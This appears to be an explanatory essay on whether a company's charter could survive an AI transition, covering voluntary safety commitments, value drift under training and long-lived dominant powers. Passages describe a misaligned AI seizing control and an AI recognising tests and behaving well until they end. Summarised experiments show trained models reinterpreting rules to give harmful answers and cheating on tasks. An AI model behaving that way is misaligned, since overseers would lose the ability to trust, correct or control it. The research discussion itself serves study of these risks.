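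On 3 December the signatories and the administration agreed on dates for commitments that had none in September. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also said they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post).

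These promises are voluntary, and nobody can compel the companies to keep them. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government could still apply pressure through contracts or new legislation, so the Accord may have more practical force than its legal status suggests. Its main effect on a transition might be to let an auditor notice that a company is pulling ahead, or that one person has gained too much control over its models.

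An auditor or safety team, however, needs someone who will listen. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the people who receive the warnings are the ones seeking control, an internal team's report may be accurate and still change nothing. The reported commitments also cover only safety controls and auditing, not how a winner should treat other companies' property, other countries' laws or the losers' charters, so a company could meet every deadline and still keep all the power it gained.

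### Commitments on paper and commitments in a model

A written promise depends on people reading it and complying, willingly or because they are forced to, while a trained commitment directly shapes how the model behaves. Suppose a chief executive orders the winning AI to falsify an election. If only the company charter forbids this, the directors have to find out about the order, agree that it breaches the charter and stop it in time. If training has made the AI unwilling to falsify elections, it refuses when the order arrives. The chief executive then has to retrain the model, replace it or trick it, all of which take time and may require help from people who could object.

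A written commitment is easier to check than one trained into a model, because a court can read a clause and everyone can see when it changes. Training only approximates the text that developers had in mind, and they cannot look inside a model to check that it learned the intended rule. A model might learn to refuse requests that look like election fraud but help with a version it does not recognise. If someone removes the commitment in a later training run, outsiders may not notice for months.

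| | On paper | Trained into a model |
|---|---|---|
| How it takes effect | People comply or force others to | The AI acts on it directly |
| How someone gets round it | By ignoring it, if nobody can enforce it | By retraining, replacing or deceiving the AI |
| What outsiders can verify | The exact wording | Behaviour in tests |
| How it fails by accident | People disagree about its meaning | The AI learns something slightly different |

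Forethought's 2026 work on AI character, meaning the dispositions that govern how a model behaves, argues that a model's trained dispositions could outlast its maker's intentions. They may also last after the maker has lost control of the model. For example, a company might train its AI to be even-handed between political parties, and a government might seize the company a year later. The officials would then own a model with the company's idea of fairness. If they are in a hurry, they may put it to work across the civil service before considering whether to retrain it. By the time they consider it, the model may be advising them on that decision and helping to build the next model.

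A value from the charter that was trained into the AI could keep shaping events even after the charter had lost all legal force. This is one of the better chances a company's values have of lasting if a government controls the AI, so the details of training matter at least as much as the details of incorporation. A mistake in training or a hidden loyalty could persist in the same way. How long any of these last depends on whether AI systems can keep their values fixed through many rounds of retraining.

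### When the AI itself is the controller

All of this assumes that some person or group is directing the AI. A misaligned AI has goals that its developers did not intend. If it gained a decisive advantage, those goals would persist and might be locked in almost perfectly. For everyone else the transition would be a reset, because property claims, constitutions, promises between governments and company charters would all lose their force, including the winning company's own charter.

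There are partial exceptions. An AI that still needed human workers might keep courts and wages for as long as they were useful. An AI might also have learned a distorted version of what its developers wanted. If they tried to train it to benefit people, and it instead learned to make people report that they were satisfied, a recognisable version of the developers' goal would survive, but the charter's founders would reject it. Neither exception would do much to help a specific law or promise last.

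Leading developers' statements give little reason to dismiss the possibility of an AI taking control. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In OpenAI's April 2026 principles, Altman expects AI's emergent behaviour to become harder to predict as the technology advances. Neither statement is specifically about an AI taking control, and companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so these statements are little help in estimating how likely that outcome is.

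A fast takeoff would leave developers little time to study each new system before the next one arrived. Good behaviour under testing is also weaker evidence for an AI that could take control of the world, because it may be able to recognise a test and behave well until it ends. An estimate of a charter's chances should therefore include some probability that no human controls the winning AI, before considering who sits on the board. If that probability is 20%, for example, even a charter that any human controller would certainly uphold has at most about an 80% chance of governing what the winner does.

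## Checking whether AI systems can hold values unchanged

Suppose the winning company's directors do control its AI, and they want the charter to govern what it does for centuries. They have to preserve the data, so that no errors enter the charter's text or the AI that has learned it. They have to preserve the interpretation, so that "benefit everyone" still means what the founders meant by it, even in situations they never imagined. And they have to preserve the motivation, so that an AI that understands the charter still acts on it after years of learning. Arguments about whether AI can preserve values often treat these as one problem, even though engineers largely know how to preserve data and nobody yet knows how to guarantee an AI's motivation.

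### Keeping the data intact

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a written document is an incomplete record of what its writers valued. The Bible's writers have had more influence than people who left no writing, but nobody can now work out what they would have thought of the dilemmas that new technologies create. Advanced AI would let people preserve a whole mind, which is a fuller record. If scientists learn to copy human brains into software, copies of the founders' minds could answer questions about the charter. Failing that, an AI could discuss awkward cases with the founders at length, and the company could then save that AI with a large record of their views.

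A stored mind is a long string of numbers, so digital error correction can protect it. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two copies err. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to err, and the chance falls to about 0.001%.

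| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong result if errors are independent | Chance if one flaw affects every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 1% |

Voting cannot correct a flaw that every copy shares, because the copies all give the same wrong answer. If a shared flaw accounts for just 0.1 percentage points of each copy's 1% risk, adding more copies cannot bring the total risk below 0.1%.

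Random hardware faults are close to independent, so majority voting among several copies protects stored data well. Suppose each bit in a petabyte of memory (a million gigabytes) has a 1.5-in-100-billion chance of flipping on a given day. Without correction, about 120,000 bits would flip daily. If the company stores every bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value each day, the chance of losing any bit in a billion years is about 0.01%, provided someone keeps replacing worn-out hardware.

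An AI is harder to protect from errors while it is running than while it is stored, because a mistake in one step feeds into the next. The remedy is to run each step several times on different hardware and pass on the most common result. To keep the overall risk of failure steady as the number of operations, w, grows, each operation's failure rate has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/w. Each extra copy cuts that rate by a roughly constant factor, so the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of w, and the total number of operations rises from w to about w log w. When w goes from a million to a trillion, the number of copies of each operation only doubles, and more efficient schemes need even less computation.

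An earthquake or meteor can damage every copy in a building at once, so the company would keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

### Keeping the interpretation intact

Two hundred years after the transition, someone might make a trillion copies of his own mind and demand a share of the benefits for each. Even if the charter's text were intact, it wouldn't settle the claim.

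*AGI and Lock-in* describes starting a fresh copy of the original AI, with no experience of the intervening centuries, and asking it to judge. The copy would still have to learn some facts about the new world, and the choice and order of those facts might sway it. For an important decision, the institution would therefore start many copies, brief each one differently, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer.

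It is not obvious whether a new judgment is value drift or a sensible response to new information. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs of drift. The AI's wishes might plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly. A less informed copy, after hearing an honest summary of the newer AI's reasoning, might be confident that the newer AI has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. Or the judgment might depend on something the copies consider irrelevant, such as which argument they heard first.

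MacAskill applies the same method to a constitution in his essay for Forethought. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The AGI then either runs the country itself or settles disputes for military and police AIs that all obey the constitution. The government stores the AGI's original weights in several places and reloads them from time to time to check that the working AGIs, whose weights change as they learn, still hold to their original goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

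By 1791 Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank, so a government that consulted their ghosts would sometimes get conflicting answers. A single saved AI avoids open disagreement, but only because someone has already decided whose interpretation it learned.

A more serious objection is that a persuasive argument could exploit a flaw in the AI's reasoning. Imagine a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds what looks like a proof that a new kind of digital mind experiences twice as much pleasure for the same energy. The proof is wrong, but it exploits a weakness that every AI in that civilisation has. Fresh copies of the original share the weakness, so they accept the proof whatever order they hear its steps in, and the civilisation fills up with minds that feel nothing. This outcome also belongs in the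 right-hand column of the table.

Defenders of the scheme can reply that people and differently built AIs could examine the proof under many conditions, and that a civilisation with plenty of time that stays open to criticism may be unlikely to remain stuck in an error. This helps with mistakes that someone can notice, but gives less protection against a weakness that every available reviewer shares.

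Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that the safest remedy might be much cruder. A sufficiently fearful institution could avoid any argument that its AIs disagreed about, train weak AIs to recognise and block such arguments, and in the extreme stop all progress in philosophy. It could also stop technological progress, so that no new situations arose that required judgment. They note that an institution that stopped technological progress too early might not be able to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Stopping only philosophy may also be impractical, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

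They also concede that everyone who reflects carefully enough may end up with similar values, whatever they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve distinctive values. Such a refusal would fit poorly with a charter that promises to benefit everyone, because keeping that promise involves thinking about what benefits people.

### Keeping the motivation intact while the system learns

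People's values change when they go hungry, grow old, want to fit in or hear a new argument. Most of these causes needn't affect an AI. But an AI that governs anything has to keep learning, and if its goals are spread through the rest of its knowledge, as human goals seem to be, learning may alter them. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because it only ensures that a program runs as written, and a program running as written can still gradually change the AI's goals.

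*AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes giving as little power as possible to AIs that have been learning for a long time. An AI that does routine work could return to a tested state every day. One that has to spend months on an engineering problem would work under copies of itself that had spent much less time on it and had to approve each new design. Several near-identical AIs could do the same task so that random drift in one of them stood out. The institution would also test its AIs in simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. (Resetting minds this way could be a grave wrong if AI systems have moral status, as the authors acknowledge, though an unscrupulous winner might not care.)

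An AI that behaved well only under testing could wait to misbehave until it saw something it knew testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Supervising the AI closely whenever something unprecedented happens would reduce this risk, as would reliable tools for reading its goals directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually build AI transparent enough for its goals to be read this way. As of December 2026, such tools are not yet dependable enough to be the main safeguard.

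In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve, especially in chaotic systems. Future AI might be a society of interacting parts with no overall goal, like an economy or an ecosystem. Its values would then emerge from those interactions, so nobody could preserve them by protecting one file. This is a strong objection to the idea that values will stabilise by themselves, but it is weaker against a single winner that designs its AIs as a hierarchy and can edit or switch off the parts that deviate. Tomasik grants that permanent conformity looks more achievable in a digital society than it was for past totalitarian states.

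He also points out that software is much easier to change than a brain. Human brains evolve slowly, which has probably kept some core values stable, whereas someone can rewrite an AI's goals in an afternoon. AI could therefore speed up drift unless someone deliberately preserves its goals. But being easy to copy and edit also makes resets possible, so the effect on drift depends on whether the controller uses them.

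Self-improvement raises the hardest problem. Tomasik quotes an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI which modifies itself a billion times is practically certain to go wrong unless it proves each change correct. If each change has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving all billion changes. If the risk per change is one in a hundred million, their chance of surviving is about one in 22,000. Tomasik doubts that proving each change correct is possible for AIs that learn in ways nobody can fully interpret.

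Checking each new version against the stored original would stop small errors from accumulating unnoticed, but the original may be too limited to judge a much more intelligent successor. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that human-level AI is enough for lock-in, so a dominant institution could decline to build anything smarter. Or it could make each version only slightly more capable than the last and have many fast copies of the previous version check the new one. With this second option, each version judges the next, so an early mistake can carry forward.

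Both options also require the winner to go slowly, which it can't do while competitors are a few months behind. The charter's motivation is therefore in most danger during the takeoff, when the company is constantly retraining its AI. Tomasik expects goals to drift so much before anyone learns to preserve them that the values finally preserved may be almost completely alien to people today. A fast takeoff leaves fewer years for drift, which favours present values, but the AI may be retrained as many times as in a slow one.

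### What further training does to a model's values

Researchers can already test how stable trained values are in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers first train such a model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining). They then train it on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and reward it for successful ones (reinforcement learning). Each later stage can change what the model learned earlier.

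Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave a model the job of assigning ships to trade routes under a seven-clause charter very like a company's. They trained it on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which obeying the charter was also the most profitable choice. When charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the decisions, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts.

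The second model could still recite the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as the first, but the charter no longer motivated its behavior. Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. In a related test with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but then chose the more profitable ship.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that a model can also reinterpret its rules to suit a new motivation. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules, one of which forbade helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for a model that had never learned the constitution.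 After 120 steps, the two were about equal. In the constitution-trained model, 92% of harmful answers included an initial argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% in the other model.

Rewarding the model for following the constitution during the same training slowed the change but did not stop it, and reminding the model of the rules afterwards did not restore its refusals. Some of the constitution's influence lasted outside the behaviour the researchers rewarded. In a separate run that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the constitution-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on unrelated written tasks.

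Both experiments deliberately rewarded models for breaking their rules, and a winner that wanted to keep its charter would try to avoid that. Khursheed and colleagues used only one small model. Baines and colleagues used models of up to 110 billion parameters and warn that leading companies may use better methods. But rewards can conflict with a charter by accident, particularly when a company is in a hurry, and 2% of a training set is easy to overlook.

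Several results are more encouraging for preservation. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and fairness in 5% of its reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). When they later fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misaligned behaviour fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through any reinforcement learning. The difference may therefore arise because a large amount of reinforcement learning entrenches whatever a model already does, good or bad.

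Ordinary training can weaken values too, even when nothing in it opposes them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instilled values in some models from the start of pretraining and later trained all its models on 60,000 chemistry texts. Every model's values weakened, though the models that had learned them from the start still held them more strongly than the others. Attempts to talk the models into harmful answers succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and 20–60% of the time after it. With 3,000 of the original safety examples mixed into the chemistry texts, the rate after training was about 2%. A controller that kept its original training data could use the same remedy, which requires relatively few examples.

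A model's values may appear stable only because nothing has pushed them to change. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning set the models' values early. One model's shift towards neutrality on immigration was nearly complete after 9% of the training. A later stage, in which models learn which of two answers people prefer, changed little because the two answers in standard datasets usually expressed almost the same values. When the researchers used pairs that expressed clearly different values, the models' values changed.

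It is still unclear which values last best. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to revert to tendencies from pretraining, which suggests that a charter would last better if developers instilled it early. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training models after pretraining on about 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made no consistent difference to how the models acted as agents once they had learned to reason.

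The charter's content may also affect how well a model keeps its values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained 64 copies of a small model on different sets of six values and found that more coherent sets tended to hold up better under attack (a moderate correlation of 0.43). Anthropic has found that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing it examples alone. But Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions that gave reasons for their rules and one that didn't.

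*Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes trained safety behaviour as persisting only selectively. Further training can easily damage it, yet some decisions stay the same even when a legitimate operator tells the AI to change them. A winner might find that its AI had lost a commitment the winner cared about and kept making a mistake after being told to correct it.

### What long use does, and whether old copies can check new ones

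An AI's behaviour can also drift without any retraining. A *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift tested agents in a simulated stock-trading job. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could keep to its assigned goal over as many as 100,000 tokens of work, but every agent drifted to some degree, more often by failing to sell unsuitable stocks than by buying them. Newer agents resist this kind of drift well. However, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) shows that when they take over from a weaker agent that has already drifted, and they can see the record of its work, they often continue in the same direction.

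Memory has a similar effect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored notes in agents' memory about a user's personality, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, then gave the agents tasks where those traits should have made no difference. All eight models made worse choices, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the notes were neutral.

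These findings support the case for resets, because in each experiment the unwanted influence came from text in the agent's context, and a fresh copy without that text would not be affected. The findings also suggest that an institution should be careful about what it tells the fresh copy, since a long record of its successors' reasoning could make it drift in the same way.

The saved original also has to understand its successor's reasoning to check it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can verify puts no upper limit on how far a model's use of language can drift. The paper also finds that models from the same starting point become harder for one another to read when the tasks are new to them. A fast takeoff would involve a great deal of training on new tasks, so even a perfectly preserved original might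 be unable to follow its successor's reasoning, unless the company accepted slower progress to keep that reasoning readable.

Even detecting drift takes some care. If a model misbehaves in 0.4% of test answers one month and 0.9% the next, that is a rise from four to nine in a thousand answers, which could easily be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first measures how much apparent drift is noise. The researchers then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on medical advice with varying shares of harmful content, and found a clear shift towards self-interested behaviour. Regular checks would have to test what an AI does as well as what it says about its values, given how well the ship-assigning model could recite its charter.

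None of these experiments tested the full scheme from *AGI and Lock-in*, which combines a protected original, frequent resets and many supervising copies. They are good evidence that today's models don't hold values steady on their own, but much weaker evidence about what a rich and patient controller could achieve with better AI.

### Building in controlled change

Preserving the founders' values perfectly would also preserve any errors in them. A change in values could therefore be a correction, though the discussion so far has treated it as a failure. An alternative is to set fixed rules for how an AI's values may change and leave most of the values themselves open.

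Under this approach, the AI spreads its confidence over many moral views and shifts it only as far as new evidence or arguments require. It never treats a view as certain without good reason, because no evidence could change a confidence of 100%. By contrast, an AI that is 99% confident in a moral principle should drop to about 9% if it meets evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the principle is false.

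Some rules would stay fixed so that mistakes could still be corrected. The AI would have to protect existing people's basic rights, preserve a variety of independent views, and avoid irreversible steps unless the case for them was extremely strong. It would record the reasons for every change so that later generations could reverse a mistake, and no AI could approve changes to its own values. Small, reversible changes could happen quickly, while changes to the rules for making changes would take far longer. Correcting values over time would be much easier than getting them exactly right at the start.

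Keeping a procedure for revising values avoids having to settle moral philosophy before a takeoff, but it preserves less. An AI might follow every rule of revision and still arrive, over centuries, at values the founders would have hated. It might also steer the process by choosing which evidence people see. Someone has to decide what counts as moral evidence, which is itself a disputed moral question. A general procedure is less likely than a specific promise to break when circumstances change, but it is harder to recognise and may lose what made the promise worth keeping.

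The company could use its saved original in either design. If the directors want the charter frozen, a fresh copy of the original can veto any departure from the charter. If they want controlled change, the copy can explain what the founders meant and why, and later generations may decide, after hearing it, that the founders were mistaken.

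## Checking whether anything could remove the winner

An AI that stays faithful to the charter can do little to protect it once somebody else is in power. A new ruler could delete the saved original, or keep it and never consult it. So the charter also depends on its protector staying in power, and earlier empires all eventually lost power.

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses four of the things that have ended or transformed past governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion. It uses them to explain why the instability of past governments may be a poor guide to how stable a single power with advanced AI would be.

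### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a regime without fighting. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

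A power that governed the whole world would face no foreign armies, and its citizens would have no better-run country to compare it with. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make the state more secure, because officials can follow the rule "avoid all change" more easily than a rule against only changes that threaten the regime.

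For this to work, the winner has to dominate everyone who could threaten it, and wealth alone may not be enough. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP, but Assadi notes that it has far more than a twentieth of the South's political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. A winner with 95% of the world economy might still have to bargain with whoever held the other 5% if they kept their missiles.

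### Ageing and succession

Caplan considers succession the biggest source of ideological change in the communist states. In a summary of his argument for Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives and began moving China towards a market economy.

Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes face a dilemma. To last, they need successors who still believe in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, they must also expose those future leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. He concludes that the great dangers are technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards world government.

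Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, found a much smaller effect. He fitted a statistical model to records of political leaders and estimated that dictators who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer on average than the roughly twelve they last now. Few dictators die of natural causes, and most lose power to the ambitious people around them.

When a dictator dies in office, the regime usually survives. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when leaders left power through coups, civil wars or other means. *When Dictators Die*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, therefore concludes that the deaths of ageing autocrats are unlikely to bring much political opening.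 The comparison exaggerates the stabilising effect of a natural death, since a ruler who keeps power until he dies probably already had a secure regime.

These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Communist Party ruled for another 38 years after Stalin, so a study of regimes counts his death as a case of stability, but it mattered enormously to people in the labour camps. Caplan's measure is more relevant to a particular law or promise, because a successor from the same party can drop a commitment without a change of regime.

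Sandberg's estimate also assumes that every danger except ageing remains. As a rough model, suppose a dictator faces the same risk of losing power every year and lasts twelve years on average, which makes the yearly risk 1/12. If ending ageing raises the average to sixteen years, the yearly risk falls to 1/16, so ageing accounted for 1/48. Ending every other danger but not ageing would then give an average of 48 years, and ending both would leave nothing to remove him. So ending ageing adds little for a ruler surrounded by rivals, but a great deal for one whose ministers and guards are loyal machines. Four extra years on average could also mean two hundred extra years for one dictator in fifty and none for the rest.

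AI might solve the succession problem in several ways. Faster medical research could stop leaders from ageing. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A ruler who didn't want to live forever could design successors with the right preferences.

Copying a ruler can help keep a regime in power only if the copies cooperate. Human goals are partly selfish, so a thousand copies of Stalin might each want to be in charge. AI systems built to share one goal would avoid that conflict, provided engineers could give them the goal and keep it from changing.

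A winner could also keep succession going on purpose. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, mainly because they live longer and have become better at holding on to power. The average age of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, which Nyrup attributes to institutions that force regular turnover. If those institutions survived the transition, leaders would keep changing even if nobody died.

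### New technology

New technology can change which values help a society succeed. Farming let people live in much larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably weakened the egalitarian values of earlier societies. Technology also affects which ideas spread, as when the printing press helped Protestantism.

A single winner might be so far ahead that no invention could let a powerless group overtake it. Civilisation might also eventually reach technological maturity, the point at which nearly everything has been discovered, and the surprises would stop. Long before then, advanced AI could help leaders foresee an invention's effects and avoid ruinous mistakes.

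Until technological maturity, though, the winner has to get every dangerous invention first or stop other people from using it. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, so a technology can make a minor power much stronger very quickly. Rulers also can't list in advance all the ideas that might overturn their rule. In the year 600, someone predicting which state would control the Middle East and North Africa might have considered Persia and Byzantium, but would have missed the rise of Islam.

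### Rebellion

Coups succeed when soldiers or security forces carry them out, or at least stand aside. Loyal AI systems would do neither, and a revolt without inside help would fail against a strong enough regime. Strikes would also fail if AI ran the power stations and factories. A dictator could even do without secret police if most of the population were eventually digital beings designed by the regime to approve of it, a possibility Forethought raises.

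This depends on the AI systems staying loyal to the regime. Automation removes one danger to the regime but adds another, because anyone who gained control of an automated army's instructions would control the whole army at once.

Citizens could keep some power even if AI systems prevented revolutions. A constitution could let people replace the government by voting and still have AI systems stop anyone who tried to do it by force. Its protections would then be safe from rebels, though voters could still remove them.

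80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says it would be very hard to eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, even for a regime that already controls much of the world. If the winner had an independent 80% chance of removing each of the four causes of instability, it would have only a 41% chance of removing them all. In practice the chances are linked, because loyal AI would help against all four. Success with one therefore makes success with the others more likely, but a flaw in that AI could bring back several of them at once.

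### Surviving disasters and preventing rivals

Natural disasters are a much smaller threat than other people. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that one will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. Pandemics wouldn't affect it directly. Computer viruses might evolve by accident, as biological ones do, but error correction would nearly eliminate the copying errors that help produce new variants. Different tasks and experiences would still make AI systems differ slightly, so the institution would have to watch for self-copying bugs.

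The sun will probably end complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, so a power that wanted to last longer would have to settle other solar systems. Settlements too far apart to communicate could still keep the same values and carry identical instructions for resolving any differences if they met again.

The argument about rivals assumes a power that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can build as many loyal AI systems as it needs. In the extreme, it could assign one to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced AI chips, which together probably match or exceed a human brain's computing power. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. A hundredfold fall in price would cut this to $7 trillion. Computing prices have historically fallen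 between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and AI could also make the world much richer.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that a dominant power would need to go so far. It would mainly have to control powerful weapons and stop people from leaving for unclaimed parts of space and building a rival civilisation there. They are least sure about cybersecurity, because some attacks might cause worldwide damage only in a highly centralised world. AI systems may also be harder to watch than people, because a loyal AI might not understand what a more capable one was doing. The winner would therefore have to stay at the frontier of AI or ban any AI better than its own.

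The authors consider this part of their case solid, but are somewhat less certain that AI systems would stay loyal. They are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, since a civilisation could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. To last for trillions of years, it would also have to travel through space, survive physical events that nobody can yet predict, and perhaps deal with aliens.

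Aliens are the main exception, because they could be as powerful as the winner when the two first meet. That meeting is probably billions of years away, so it matters little for a charter meant to last a few centuries. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. These estimates are about what a determined and already dominant power could do. The chance that the company in the example becomes such a power could be much lower.

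### The arithmetic of lock-in escape velocity

The winner wouldn't need all this protection on its first day if it reached lock-in escape velocity, where each secure period helps to secure a longer one. It also wouldn't have to decide at the start what to make permanent, so a group unsure of its values could secure its position first and settle those values over centuries.

Suppose the secure periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, each twice as long as the one before. Ten periods then take 10,230 years. If the chance of losing power is p₁ in the first period, p₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving n periods is

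(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The result depends on how the winner's chance of losing power changes from one period to the next. In each column below, that chance is 10% in the first period.

| Periods survived | Years elapsed | Chance stays at 10% | Chance is 10% divided by the period's number | Chance halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 79% | 82% |
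| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12% | 69% | 81% |
| 40 | 11 trillion | 1.5% | 65% | 81% |

The winner has some chance of lasting forever exactly when p₁ + p₂ + … adds up to a finite number, provided no single period is certain to be fatal. If the chance of losing power starts at 10% and halves each period, the sum is 10% + 5% + 2.5% + …, or 20%. The total chance of losing power can't exceed that sum, so the chance of survival stays above 80%, levelling off at about 81%. If the chance of losing power stays at 10% each period, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero.

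Keeping the risk at 10% per period is already a considerable achievement, because each period is twice as long as the last. The tenth lasts 5,120 years, and the winner is as safe over that span as it was over the first ten years. Yet even though its yearly risk halves with each period, it almost certainly loses power in the end. Permanence therefore requires the yearly risk to fall faster than this.

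The fourth column shows why we shouldn't take "forever" too seriously. The sum of its risks also has no limit, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows indefinitely, but the winner still has a 65% chance of lasting 11 trillion years. For practical purposes, how quickly the risk falls early on matters more than whether the sum is finite. When the risk halves each period, nearly nine-tenths of the total chance of losing power comes in the first seventy years.

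Even a tiny risk adds up if it never falls. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century is about one in a million per year. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. The case for stability over many millions of years therefore requires AI civilisations to be much harder to destroy than humanity is now.

The first few decades might also be more eventful than any in history. AI systems that think much faster than people could speed up plots, inventions and wars. If a century's worth of events happened every year, a 10% risk of removal per century would become a 10% risk per year, and the winner would have a 35% chance of surviving its first decade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such turmoil to push leaders towards stability, because leaders might have to restructure society just to stay safe for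 the rest of their own lives. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checks on important AI systems, making their rule last much longer might take little extra effort.

### Hanson's case that large institutions decay

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the risk would keep falling. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he points out that many large systems get worse with age. As programmers add features to software and adapt it to new hardware, they tie together parts that used to be separate. The program becomes harder to change, until people discard it and write a new one. Laws become tangled similarly, though the emperor Justinian simplified Rome's. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added a reference to a 2023 study that found signs of ageing in premodern states.

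Competitive systems often behave differently. Industries with many firms keep innovating even as individual firms decline, and life on Earth keeps producing new forms although every organism dies. Industries innovate much less when a few firms dominate or when regulation is strict and globally coordinated. Hanson leaves open which kind of system a world government would be. A singleton seems closer to one huge firm than to an industry, unless it deliberately leaves room for competition.

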